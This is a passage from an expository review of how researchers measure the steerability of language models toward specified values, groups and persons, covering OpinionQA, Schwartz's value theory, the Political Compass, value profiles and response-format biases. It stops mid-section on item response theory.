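# Measuring how far language models can be steered toward specified values and perspectives

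## What steerability means, and how it differs from a model's default views

Steerability is the degree to which someone can make a language model express a specified set of values, or the perspective of a specified person or group. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then usually train it further to follow requests and give answers that human raters prefer. This further training produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind nearly all chat assistants.

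If a user asks a language model whether the death penalty should exist, or whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one, the answer will often lean one way even though the user has mentioned no values of their own. A model's *default profile* is the pattern of its answers over many questions when nothing is steering it. *Steering* is a deliberate change to what the model expresses, and the *steering target* is the set of values, position, group or person it should represent instead. Measuring steerability means finding how far, and how accurately, steering moves the model from its default profile toward the target. This requires the model's default answers, its answers under steering, and some evidence of how the target would answer.

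Developers of adaptable assistants want these figures because one default cannot suit everyone who asks for advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried several ways of fitting advice to individuals, using 152 value profiles drawn from a survey of 959 Americans. The advice matched a person's profile better when the prompt listed only the few values relevant to the question than when it described the person's demographics or listed all 19 values in the survey. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents worry about whether the model reproduces the disagreement within a group, not just its most common answer. Auditors look for groups that a model misrepresents and positions that a user could push it into.

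### How people steer a model

The simplest tool is the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model. A *persona prompt* tells the model to answer as a described person or group member, such as a retired Catholic from Ohio. A prompt can also contain in-context examples, which are sample questions with the target's own answers, and the model has to infer from them how the target would answer other questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Activation intervention leaves the weights alone and alters the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. A common method is to run the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses a value and one that does not, average the difference in activations, and add that average to the model's activations while it writes.

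*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering methods by where they act. Its classes include input control, which covers prompts and in-context examples, and output control, which changes how the model picks each next word.

A steerability score describes a model combined with a steering method, and the choice of method depends partly on who is steering. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tested only prompting because ordinary users often lack the computing power or access to a model's internals that other methods require, though they regarded fine-tuning and activation steering as generally more effective. But in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family and found that no activation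 method expressed a requested concept more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects. Their concepts came from a catalogue of features found inside the models, not from a theory of values, so the result is only suggestive for moral and political targets. When steering toward values specifically, Poole and Jahanbakhsh got their best fit by combining a targeted prompt with fine-tuning.

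Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that instruction-tuned models were worse than their pretrained-only counterparts at picking up subjective judgments from in-context examples. The models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. A study that steered models only with persona prompts could not have detected this weakness.

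### Default profile, representativeness and steerability

People often confuse three quantities. The default profile describes how the model answers without steering. Representativeness is how closely that profile matches the opinions of a population or group. Steerability is how far the model can be moved toward a target that someone specifies. A model can do well on representativeness and badly on steerability, or the reverse.

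Suppose a survey puts a yes-or-no question to two groups of equal size. Agreement is 80% in group A and 20% in group B, so it is 50% overall. Let a model's closeness to a group be 1 minus the gap between the share of the model's answers that agree and the share of the group that agrees, so that 1.00 is a perfect match.

| Model | Agreement by default | Representativeness of the population | Agreement when steered to A | Agreement when steered to B | Closeness to each target after steering |
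|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided but steerable | 95% | 0.55 | 78% | 22% | 0.98 |
| Balanced but stuck | 50% | 1.00 | 52% | 48% | 0.72 |
| Balanced but reversed | 50% | 1.00 | 20% | 80% | 0.40 |

The lopsided model's default answers match the population poorly, but it reproduces either group's views very well when asked. The stuck model matches the population perfectly by default, but its answers barely change when a prompt asks for a particular person's or group's view. The reversed model is adapted from an example from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Its answers change strongly when a group is named, but it gives each group the other's opinions, even though the two sets of steered answers average out to the correct national figure.

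Movement alone is therefore weak evidence. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether steering has brought the model closer to human data than it was before:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $D$ is a distance between two distributions of answers, $P_0$ is the model's default distribution, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when steered to group $g$, and $P_H^g$ is the distribution of the group members' actual answers. A positive result means that steering helped. With the gap in agreement as the distance, the stuck model gains 0.02 for either group and the reversed model loses 0.30. The lopsided model gains 0.73 for group B but only 0.13 for group A, because its default was already close to A. It ends up equally close to both groups, so a reader couldn't tell from the final scores alone how much of the match came from steering.

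### OpinionQA and the first large comparison

The modern practice of measuring these quantities against survey data goes back largely to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and privacy to family life. It reports 1,498 multiple-choice questions, but *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023), which reused the data, gives 1,476 questions and 18,339 respondents. Because Pew records each respondent's demographics, the dataset yields a distribution of answers for the whole sample and for each of 60 demographic groups.

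Santurkar and colleagues got a comparable distribution from a model by showing it the question with lettered options and recording the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. They set aside the "refused" option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

To compare two distributions, they then chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times the distance it moves when turning one distribution into the other. They chose it because survey answers usually have an order. Suppose the options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", and every respondent picks "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is nearly right, while one that puts it all on "not at all" is as wrong as possible. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences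 between the probabilities, is at its maximum of 1 for both models, whereas the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3 if the options are numbered 1 to 4.

The *alignment score* between two opinion distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$ averages this distance and turns it into a similarity:

$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

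$N$ is the number of options, so $N-1$ is the largest possible distance and the score runs from 0 to 1. The nearly right model above scores 0.67 and the wholly wrong one scores 0. Representativeness is this score computed between the model's default distribution $D_m$ and the human distribution, either for all respondents, $R_m^O = A(D_m, D_O; Q)$, or for a single group, $R_m^G = A(D_m, D_G; Q)$.

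For steerability the researchers gave the model a demographic identity before each question, in three different ways. In the version they named QA, the identity appeared as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice survey question. In BIO it appeared as a short self-description in free text. In PORTRAY the prompt told the model to pretend to be a member of the group. The steerability score keeps whichever version worked best on each question:

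$$S_m^G(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\max_{c_G} A(D_m(q; c_G), D_G(q))$$

where $c_G$ ranges over the three versions. Two features of this formula matter for reading the results. It records where the model ends up and not how far it travelled, so it means little without the default score $R_m^G$ beside it. It is also generous, since it picks the best prompt after looking at the human answers. Someone who had to settle on one version in advance could at most equal it.

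The team tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all from the GPT-3 era and since superseded. By default, none represented the American public well. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was, and most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback also changed which groups the models resembled. OpenAI's early pretrained model ada scored 0.811 with very conservative respondents and 0.798 with liberals, while the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. The newer model matched both groups less well than ada did, but it was closer to liberals than to very conservative respondents. Part of the cause was overconfidence, as the newer model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which reduced a group's varied opinions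 to the most popular one.

Santurkar and colleagues steered the models toward 22 groups on 500 questions chosen because groups often disagreed about them. Most models moved only a little closer to the group named. The improvement tended to be about the same size for every group, so the groups that a model had represented worst by default mostly remained the worst represented.

The 2023 figures do not establish how much of this applies to current systems. The polls cover one country and use only multiple-choice questions, whereas people mostly use assistants for open-ended text. Demographic labels also predict opinion only loosely. When Li and colleagues grouped the same respondents by their answers, each of the six clusters mixed people from different demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe for understanding models and warned against optimizing for it indiscriminately,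 since a model that matches a group perfectly will also match its prejudices.

### Three kinds of pluralism

OpinionQA contains two ideals: that a model should mirror a population, and that it should be able to take a named side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) separates these and adds a third. A model has *Overton pluralism* if it responds to a question with the whole range of reasonable answers; the name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. It has *steerable pluralism* if, given a question and an attribute such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, its response faithfully reflects that attribute. It has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does.

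Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. For Overton pluralism, the tester checks that the response covers the positions people hold, including expansion with exemptions. For steerable pluralism, the tester tells the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility and checks that the response follows that priority coherently. For distributional pluralism, the tester compares the model's share for each option with that option's share in a poll.

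Most tests of steerability measure steerable pluralism, including those that score a model's movement toward a target, map how far it can be steered, compare its answers with one person's, or check whether steering still works when the wording changes. *Representativeness* in the OpinionQA sense tests distributional pluralism. Comparing a model steered to a demographic group with that group's survey answers tests both kinds, which may be why surveys of the field classify OpinionQA differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a benchmark of distributional alignment, and places personalization and cultural adaptation under steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani list it under both headings. Overton pluralism needs different tests, which count how many of the views that people support appear in a response and how many of the views in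 the response are ones people support.

A model that does well on one kind may do poorly on another, though the same training can damage more than one. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on international survey questions. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of American respondents rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after. Together with Sorensen's later result on in-context examples, this suggests that instruction tuning can make a model both less representative by default and harder to steer by example.

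### What a complete measurement reports

A single score cannot capture all of this, so a complete measurement has four parts. One is *fidelity*, or how closely the steered answers match the target's actual answers. The reversed model in the invented case fails on fidelity, which we can detect only by comparing its answers with human data.

*Range* is the set of positions a model can reach on a given scale. It matters because models have different defaults, and a model that starts near one end has little room to move further in that direction. Miehling and colleagues addressed this with a steerability index that accounts for each model's starting point. In their tests, many models also moved more readily in one direction than in the other, which an average over both directions would hide.

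Steering has *consistency* if it holds when the wording, topic or language changes. Santurkar and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for whether an unsteered model sides with the same groups on every topic. They found that even generally liberal models took conservative positions on religion. Wu and Bodhwani ask that any improvement from steering persist under reasonable paraphrases of the request.

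*Side effects* are changes that the user did not request. If a user asks for a more conservative view on taxation, a changed view on religion or worse arithmetic would be a side effect. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures steering error in a way that separates side effects from *miscalibration*, which is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction. As a control, Wu and Bodhwani use questions on which the human groups hardly differ, where steering toward one group should leave the answers largely unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together as an intervention gets stronger, so a method can improve its score for the intended effect just by using a stronger intervention.

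## Choosing the values or positions to steer toward

To measure steering, a tester needs a target that can be compared with a model's answers. A description such as "more traditional" or "like my grandmother" can go in a prompt, but it doesn't give the tester a way to score the answers. Testers usually use a coordinate system, which is a fixed set of dimensions with a rule for turning answers into a number on each one. The target, the model's default profile and its steered answers are then points in the same space, and the tester can measure the distances between them. The score doesn't reflect changes in the model's answers on subjects that the dimensions leave out.

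### Schwartz's basic values

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide people's choices across many situations. His theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone). A later version divides them into 19. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that applies psychological tests to models and finds that researchers use Schwartz's theory more than any other value theory.

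Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with values that express compatible motives next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, self-direction is next to stimulation, and both are opposite conformity. The circle has four broad regions, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

The current questionnaire has 57 short portraits of people, three for each of the 19 values, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles them. Researchers then centre the scores:

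$$c_i = \bar{x}_i - \bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is a respondent's average rating for value $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the same respondent's average over all 57 portraits. One unit of movement is one point on the rating scale, relative to the respondent's overall average. A rating of 5 gives a score of +1 to someone whose overall average is 4, and 0 to someone whose overall average is 5. The 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so when a model's score on one value rises, its score on at least one other must fall. Centring therefore accounts for part of any drop in the other scores.

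The human evidence behind this system is unusually broad. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) compared models with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. In such data, the circle emerges from a technique that places values close together on a plane when people's ratings of them rise and fall together. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) points out that the theory depends heavily on negative correlations. For example, people who prize achievement or power tend to give other values less weight. The system doesn't include positions on concrete questions, so two people with identical profiles can vote for opposing parties.

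### Moral Foundations, duties and rights

Moral Foundations Theory is narrower and covers only the concerns behind judgements of right and wrong. These are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and sometimes liberty, each paired with its violation. Respondents to its questionnaire rate how relevant each concern is to their moral judgements and how far they agree with moral statements, so a unit is one point on a rating scale. The psychologists who developed the theory tested the first version of the questionnaire largely on volunteers who visited their website, and drew on more countries for a 2023 revision. The theory is of little use for testing whether a model can be steered toward ambition, caution or a fondness for novelty, since those are not moral concerns.

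Other lists come from philosophy and law. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) combines 32 possible steering targets: twelve Schwartz values, six moral foundations, seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and seven classes of human rights. Ross's duties include keeping promises, making amends and not harming others, and each is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. These lists have no corresponding survey population. *VALUEFLOW*'s scale measures how strongly a text supports or rejects a value, so a judge must infer an attitude from the text. One of its sample texts, a remark that pride parades can increase tensions, is rated −4.6 for cultural rights, although a person could believe the remark and still defend the right to march. The lists also don't specify what to do when two duties conflict, which is often what a user wants to know.

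### The Political Compass and the World Values Survey

The Political Compass Test places a respondent on two axes, economic left to right and social libertarian to authoritarian. It has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement and no neutral option. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* because its fixed answers made it feasible to collect more than 260 million responses from seven models under 200,000 personas. They acknowledge that two numbers cannot fully capture political belief, and that their findings need checking in other languages and with non-Western instruments.

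A unit on this map has no fixed meaning, because a one-point move to the left can come from changed answers on several subjects. The test comes from a website rather than academic psychology, and nothing comparable to Schwartz's 49-group dataset supports its axes. Its results also depend on whether models must pick an option or may answer freely.

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask samples of people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work. Researchers combine the answers into indices, such as one running from survival values to self-expression values. Steering can then be measured as a shift in an index. The scores are usually country averages, which reveal little about any one citizen. Researchers also disagree about whether such indices can be compared across countries. *GYROval* (2026) uses the survey's index of "emancipative values" and recounts the argument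 over it. The political scientist Sokolov found that only the index's pro-choice component measures the same thing across countries, while Welzel, who created the index, considers that requirement too strict. If Sokolov is right, a model that moves from one country's score to another's may not have become more like the second country's people.

Translating between value systems adds its own errors. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) converts answers to the World Values Survey into ten Schwartz scores, using five language models to decide which values each question reflects. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity. Neither is an obvious choice, because Schwartz's theory places care for people one is close to under benevolence. Agreement among the models therefore does not show that the translation is correct.

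### Value profiles in plain text

A written profile has no axes at all. It describes in ordinary sentences what a person cares about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote such a profile, and a second model used the profile to predict that person's other ratings. The researchers measured the profile's worth by how much it improved prediction:

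$$I(\text{profile}) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, \text{profile})$$

$Y$ is the person's rating of an item $X$, and $H$ is the second model's average prediction error (log loss) on people it had not seen in training. The profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the original ratings on the four larger of six datasets, which covered American opinion polls, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. They also predicted ratings better than demographics did in every dataset that had both, except OpinionQA, where party affiliation was highly informative.

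The closest thing to a unit of measurement for a profile is a change in predicted answers. Editing one sentence of the profile may change many predictions or none, and nobody can tell which by reading it. All six datasets used fixed-choice tasks, so the results do not establish that a profile captures how someone would argue or give advice.

### One view in three systems

A hypothetical nurse wants more work visas and faster asylum decisions. She also wants heavy fines for employers who hire people without permits, because she believes such hiring undercuts wages.

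| Form of the target | What the tester records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz profile | Benevolence +1.1, universalism +0.8, security +0.6, power −1.7, and so on | Any position on immigration |
| Compass position | Economic −4.0, social −1.5 | Her reasons, and her view of immigration as distinct from her other politics |
| Written profile | The sentences above | A common scale for comparing her with others, and how much each point matters to her |

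These losses affect the score. A model steered with the Schwartz numbers could argue for open borders on grounds of universalism or for tighter ones on grounds of security, and either answer might fit her numbers. On the compass, a model could misjudge her views on visas and taxes in opposite directions and still match her position exactly because the errors cancel out. The written profile rules out both mistakes about visas, but checking it properly requires her answers to questions it doesn't already settle, such as whether seasonal workers should be able to bring their families.

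### Whether human inventories suit models

The main objection to these systems is that they were designed for people. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, argue that Schwartz's framework presumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world. They cite a statement about enjoying life's pleasures and wanting to be spoiled. Unlike a person, a language model has no comparable life experience to draw on when answering it. They add that such values are hard to express naturally in conversation.

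The objection also concerns structure, because the same score may mean different things if human values form a circle and a model's answers do not. Rozen and colleagues tested this by giving six models the Schwartz questionnaire 300 times under each of several prompts. When Google's Gemini Pro received only the questionnaire, with randomness switched off, its layout of values differed from the human one by 0.87 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. When the prompt told it to answer as a person who held a particular value, the difference fell to 0.11. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.61 to 0.10. Some of this improvement comes from the design, since the unsteered answers often varied too little to produce meaningful correlations, while the value prompts covered the whole circle. Still, the models had to fill in the values that the prompt did not mention, and they generally scored the named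 value's neighbours high and its opposites low.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found similar evidence in a model's activations. It examined the directions that correspond to the ten values, keeping the part of each that is common to default and prompted expression. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among these directions, and the values clustered according to Schwartz's four broad regions. This supports using the regions as coordinates more than it supports fine distinctions between neighbouring values.

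The format of a questionnaire can also drive the answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 tests of personality and risk preference. They describe an answer $x$, apart from random noise, as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ the trait, and $b$ a bias toward high or low answers whatever the content. The key $k$ is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both. Half the difference between the answers is 0, so the model is exactly average in anxiety, and half their sum is one point above the midpoint, which is pure bias. On the five personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.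 Proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, showed less of it than open ones but were not free of it.

These were not value inventories, so the percentages may not apply to them, though Ye and colleagues report that some models favour high or low ratings on value questionnaires too. In steerability tests, centring removes a bias that raises every answer equally, and subtracting a model's default answers from its steered answers removes a bias that is the same in both. Neither helps if the persona makes the model more inclined to agree, but reversed items can reveal that.

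The review by Ye and colleagues finds mixed results on reliability. Models often answer closed-choice personality tests consistently, but small changes in wording or option order can shift their scores, and political tests are less reliable than personality tests. The review's findings on validity are more negative. Values measured by questionnaire often differ from those expressed in open-ended conversation, and models' self-reports do not fit Schwartz's structure of values. The review concludes that an instrument does not measure the same underlying property in models as it does in people.

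The reply is that a model steered toward a human target has to be measured on the same scale as the human. If the target is a person who has completed Schwartz's questionnaire, the tester needs to know how the steered model would complete it on that person's behalf, and the statement about pleasure then concerns someone who has a life. Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction between measuring a model's own disposition and measuring its ability to simulate others, where validity depends on how faithful the role-play is. This answers the objection for steered responses but not for the default profile, where the model isn't answering on anyone's behalf, so the starting point of a movement score is less trustworthy than its end point.

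### Reading values from what models write

Testers can still use value dimensions developed for humans without giving the model a questionnaire. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) scores 5,000 model responses on each of Schwartz's ten values, with −1 if the response opposes the value, 0 if it has no clear connection with it and +1 if it supports it. The responses answer 2,500 questions designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, two for each question. GPT-4 labelled every response under five different prompts, using 58 more specific value items, and a majority vote settled each label. Where the five versions disagreed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology decided.

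One question was how much a hitman costs. A response that warned of the legal consequences and offered help received +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A response that listed prices received +1 for achievement, because it completed the task, and −1 for conformity and security. Yao and colleagues propose writing a steering target as a vector in the same space and reducing the distance between it and the model's vector. The target can come from experts' choices, a national survey or an individual's questionnaire.

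A classifier they trained on these labels was right 83.2% of the time overall, ranging from 63.0% for benevolence to 96.3% for tradition. The highest figures may overstate its ability, since a classifier can score well on values that seldom appear by always answering "no connection". A harder problem is that a survey measures how much a value matters to a person, while FULCRA records whether a text supports it. Someone who rates security highly does not mention it in every reply, so a tester must convert survey scores before using them in this space. Ye and colleagues describe a related gap. Annotators judged that a response defending wealthy people expressed power, yet people who valued conformity felt that it matched their own views better.

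### Values drawn from model behaviour

Some researchers instead draw their list of values from a model's responses. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A Claude model then identified the values in each response, producing 3,307 distinct labels, which the researchers grouped as practical, epistemic, social, protective or personal. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%. Every Schwartz value seemed to have a counterpart in the list, but few human frameworks included values like logical coherence.

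This system measures steering by the change in how often a value appears. That suits an audit of an assistant's behaviour, but the frequency also depends on what users ask for, so a fair comparison needs the same requests before and after steering. The labels can also be unreliable. When Arora and colleagues used the same extraction method with a smaller model, human annotators confirmed the target value in 77% of sampled responses overall. For empathy the figure was only 38%, perhaps because people take empathy for granted in an assistant.

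Other model-based systems have different dimensions. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) found five factors. Three resemble Schwartz values; social responsibility, for example, correlated at 0.65 with benevolence. Rationality had no correlation above 0.47 with any of the ten Schwartz values. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) derived six themes by asking models what an AI system needs to function well, and compared how 75 models and 376 people ranked them. These themes describe what makes a good AI system, so they would represent the nurse poorly.

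Questionnaires designed for language models can also lack validity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) developed a questionnaire from model behaviour and found five reliable factors, but four of them predicted neither how people perceived the models' behaviour nor objective measures of it.

### Matching the system to the purpose

A tester first needs to know what data exist about the target. A written profile is usually the best way to steer a model toward an individual, with some of that person's own answers held back for scoring. A Schwartz profile is more useful for comparing many people on one scale, or for checking whether steering toward one value produces a believable pattern in the other values. Moral foundations and lists of duties suit targets defined by moral outlook.

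For political targets, answers to separate policy questions are safer than a position on a political compass, which is better for roughly summarizing many results. For countries, testers can use individual World Values Survey questions instead of an index whose comparability is in doubt. Values drawn from conversations suit developers who want an assistant to be more candid or cautious and have no particular human in mind.

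For any system, the tester should be able to name an answer that would change if the model moved by one unit. Questionnaires need some items where agreeing raises the score and others where agreeing lowers it, or a ranking task such as the one in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), where placing one statement higher means placing another lower. If two systems meet these requirements, the one with human answers to the same items is the better choice, because measuring fidelity depends on those answers.

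## Choosing how the model gives its answers

The model has to answer in a form that the tester can score, and this *response format* can affect the result more than the steering does. A model may match a group's opinions well when it writes out percentages and badly when it picks a lettered option. It may also agree with a statement in a questionnaire and argue against it in a blog post.

### The main formats

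Suppose a tester steers a model toward the views of rural voters and asks whether fuel taxes should rise, with four options from strong support to strong opposition. One method, which OpinionQA used, is to read the *token probabilities* of the letters that label the options. A token is the word or word fragment that a model predicts at each step. A single pass through the model gives the whole distribution over the options, with no sampling error.

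Reading the probabilities of the answer options works with any model whose weights are public, but with a hosted model it works only if the provider returns them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three hosted models for which this is possible. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so an option may be missing. If the model tends to begin with "My answer is", the option letters get little probability, and the tester may be rescaling mostly noise.

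The tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works with every model and records what a user would see, but it takes many calls and the counts have sampling error. If an answer's true share is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 samples and 2.2 with 500. The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 brought a small persona-prompted model's answers closer to survey data but made more of them unusable.

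A *verbalized distribution* takes only one call, in which the model writes out the percentage of rural voters who would choose each option. Any model that can follow the format can do this. The tester gets an estimate of the group's opinions, which may differ from the answers the model gives when it answers as a member of the group. In a test about travel destinations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B named two different destinations across 300 separate requests for a single choice, and 35 in response to one request for a distribution.

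Finally, the tester can ask for free text, such as a speech or advice, and have a person or a second model classify the position it takes. This format is closest to how people use assistants, and it allows mixed or conditional views. It costs more to run, and the tester has to check the classifier against human judgement. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports all these formats.

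### Forced choices on the Political Compass

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) is the best-known demonstration that format matters. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, and ten of these studies used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option. They then tried the test's 62 statements on ten models without forcing an answer. Two versions of Mistral 7B picked one of the test's four options for 76% and 71% of the statements. Llama 2 13B did so for 45%, and three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions never did.

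In a sample of 100 of the other answers, only six were plain refusals. Ninety-five stressed that the model could not express an opinion, but 63 still gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore loses a good deal of balanced discussion. The effect of forcing also varied by model. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt worked on GPT-3.5, had almost no effect on GPT-4 and made the Llama 2 models stop answering.

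The researchers next tried ten nearly identical wordings of the multiple-choice prompt on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14.

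In the last experiment, the two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, still with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same with 23 statements, and no statement changed in the other direction for either model. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right on the compass. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, a general tendency to agree in multiple choice or disagree in free text could explain much of this apparent shift in ideology.

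These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where people will use them and limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting tested.

### Option order and labels

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, examined the token-probability method itself. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, with the answers in every possible order or a large sample of orders. If a model has no preference for a label, it should choose each of $k$ labels equally often across all orders. They measured the preference for the letter A as

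$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{model chooses "A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

A model that chooses A 40% of the time when there are four options has an A-bias of 0.15. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

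Averaging over all orders removes this preference. After averaging, the pretrained-only models gave almost equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

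This changes how to interpret a model's apparent alignment with demographic groups. Suppose a model always splits its answers 50–50, one group splits 55–45 and another 90–10. The model will match the first group better, even though its answers reflect nothing about that group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the OpinionQA polls too. Pretrained models had seemed to represent low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics especially well, and these groups also had the most evenly spread answers. The models had seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people badly, and those groups had the least evenly spread answers. After correction, most differences in alignment between groups reflected how evenly each group's answers were spread.

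Verbalized distributions have a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well they matched the unsteered percentages of OLMo 3.1 32B, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers to the survey are spread almost evenly across the options, so any near-even set of percentages would match them well. A simple safeguard is to calculate how well an even split would match each group and report that figure next to the model's score.

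### Agreement, middle options and refusals

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. People show this tendency in surveys, and their answers also depend on the options offered. If a survey removes the middle option, people who would have chosen it tend to choose the mild answers on either side. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five such effects. None matched the human pattern on all five, and all nine changed their answers in response to typos and scrambled letters that make no difference to people.

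The direction of a model's bias is hard to predict. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on classification questions about legal texts. In English, GPT-4o chose the first of two options, such as "valid" over "void", 63% of the time. When asked whether it agreed with that option, it endorsed it only 42% of the time. When asked whether it disagreed, it endorsed the option, by answering "no", 43% of the time. The other four models also endorsed the option less often under both wordings. The counts fit a tendency to reject statements better than the bias toward the word "no" that Braun describes, because endorsement fell even when "no" meant endorsing the option. Some of the fall may also be due to the original questions always listing that option first. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

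A middle option does not solve the problem of forced choices. A model that picks "neither agree nor disagree" may be expressing a moderate view, weighing two strong arguments or avoiding the question, and a tester steering a model toward moderate views needs to know which. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for recording "prefer not to answer" separately. The paper uses *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from test design that estimate each respondent's position and each question's properties together.

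Their method has two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to avoid item $i$:

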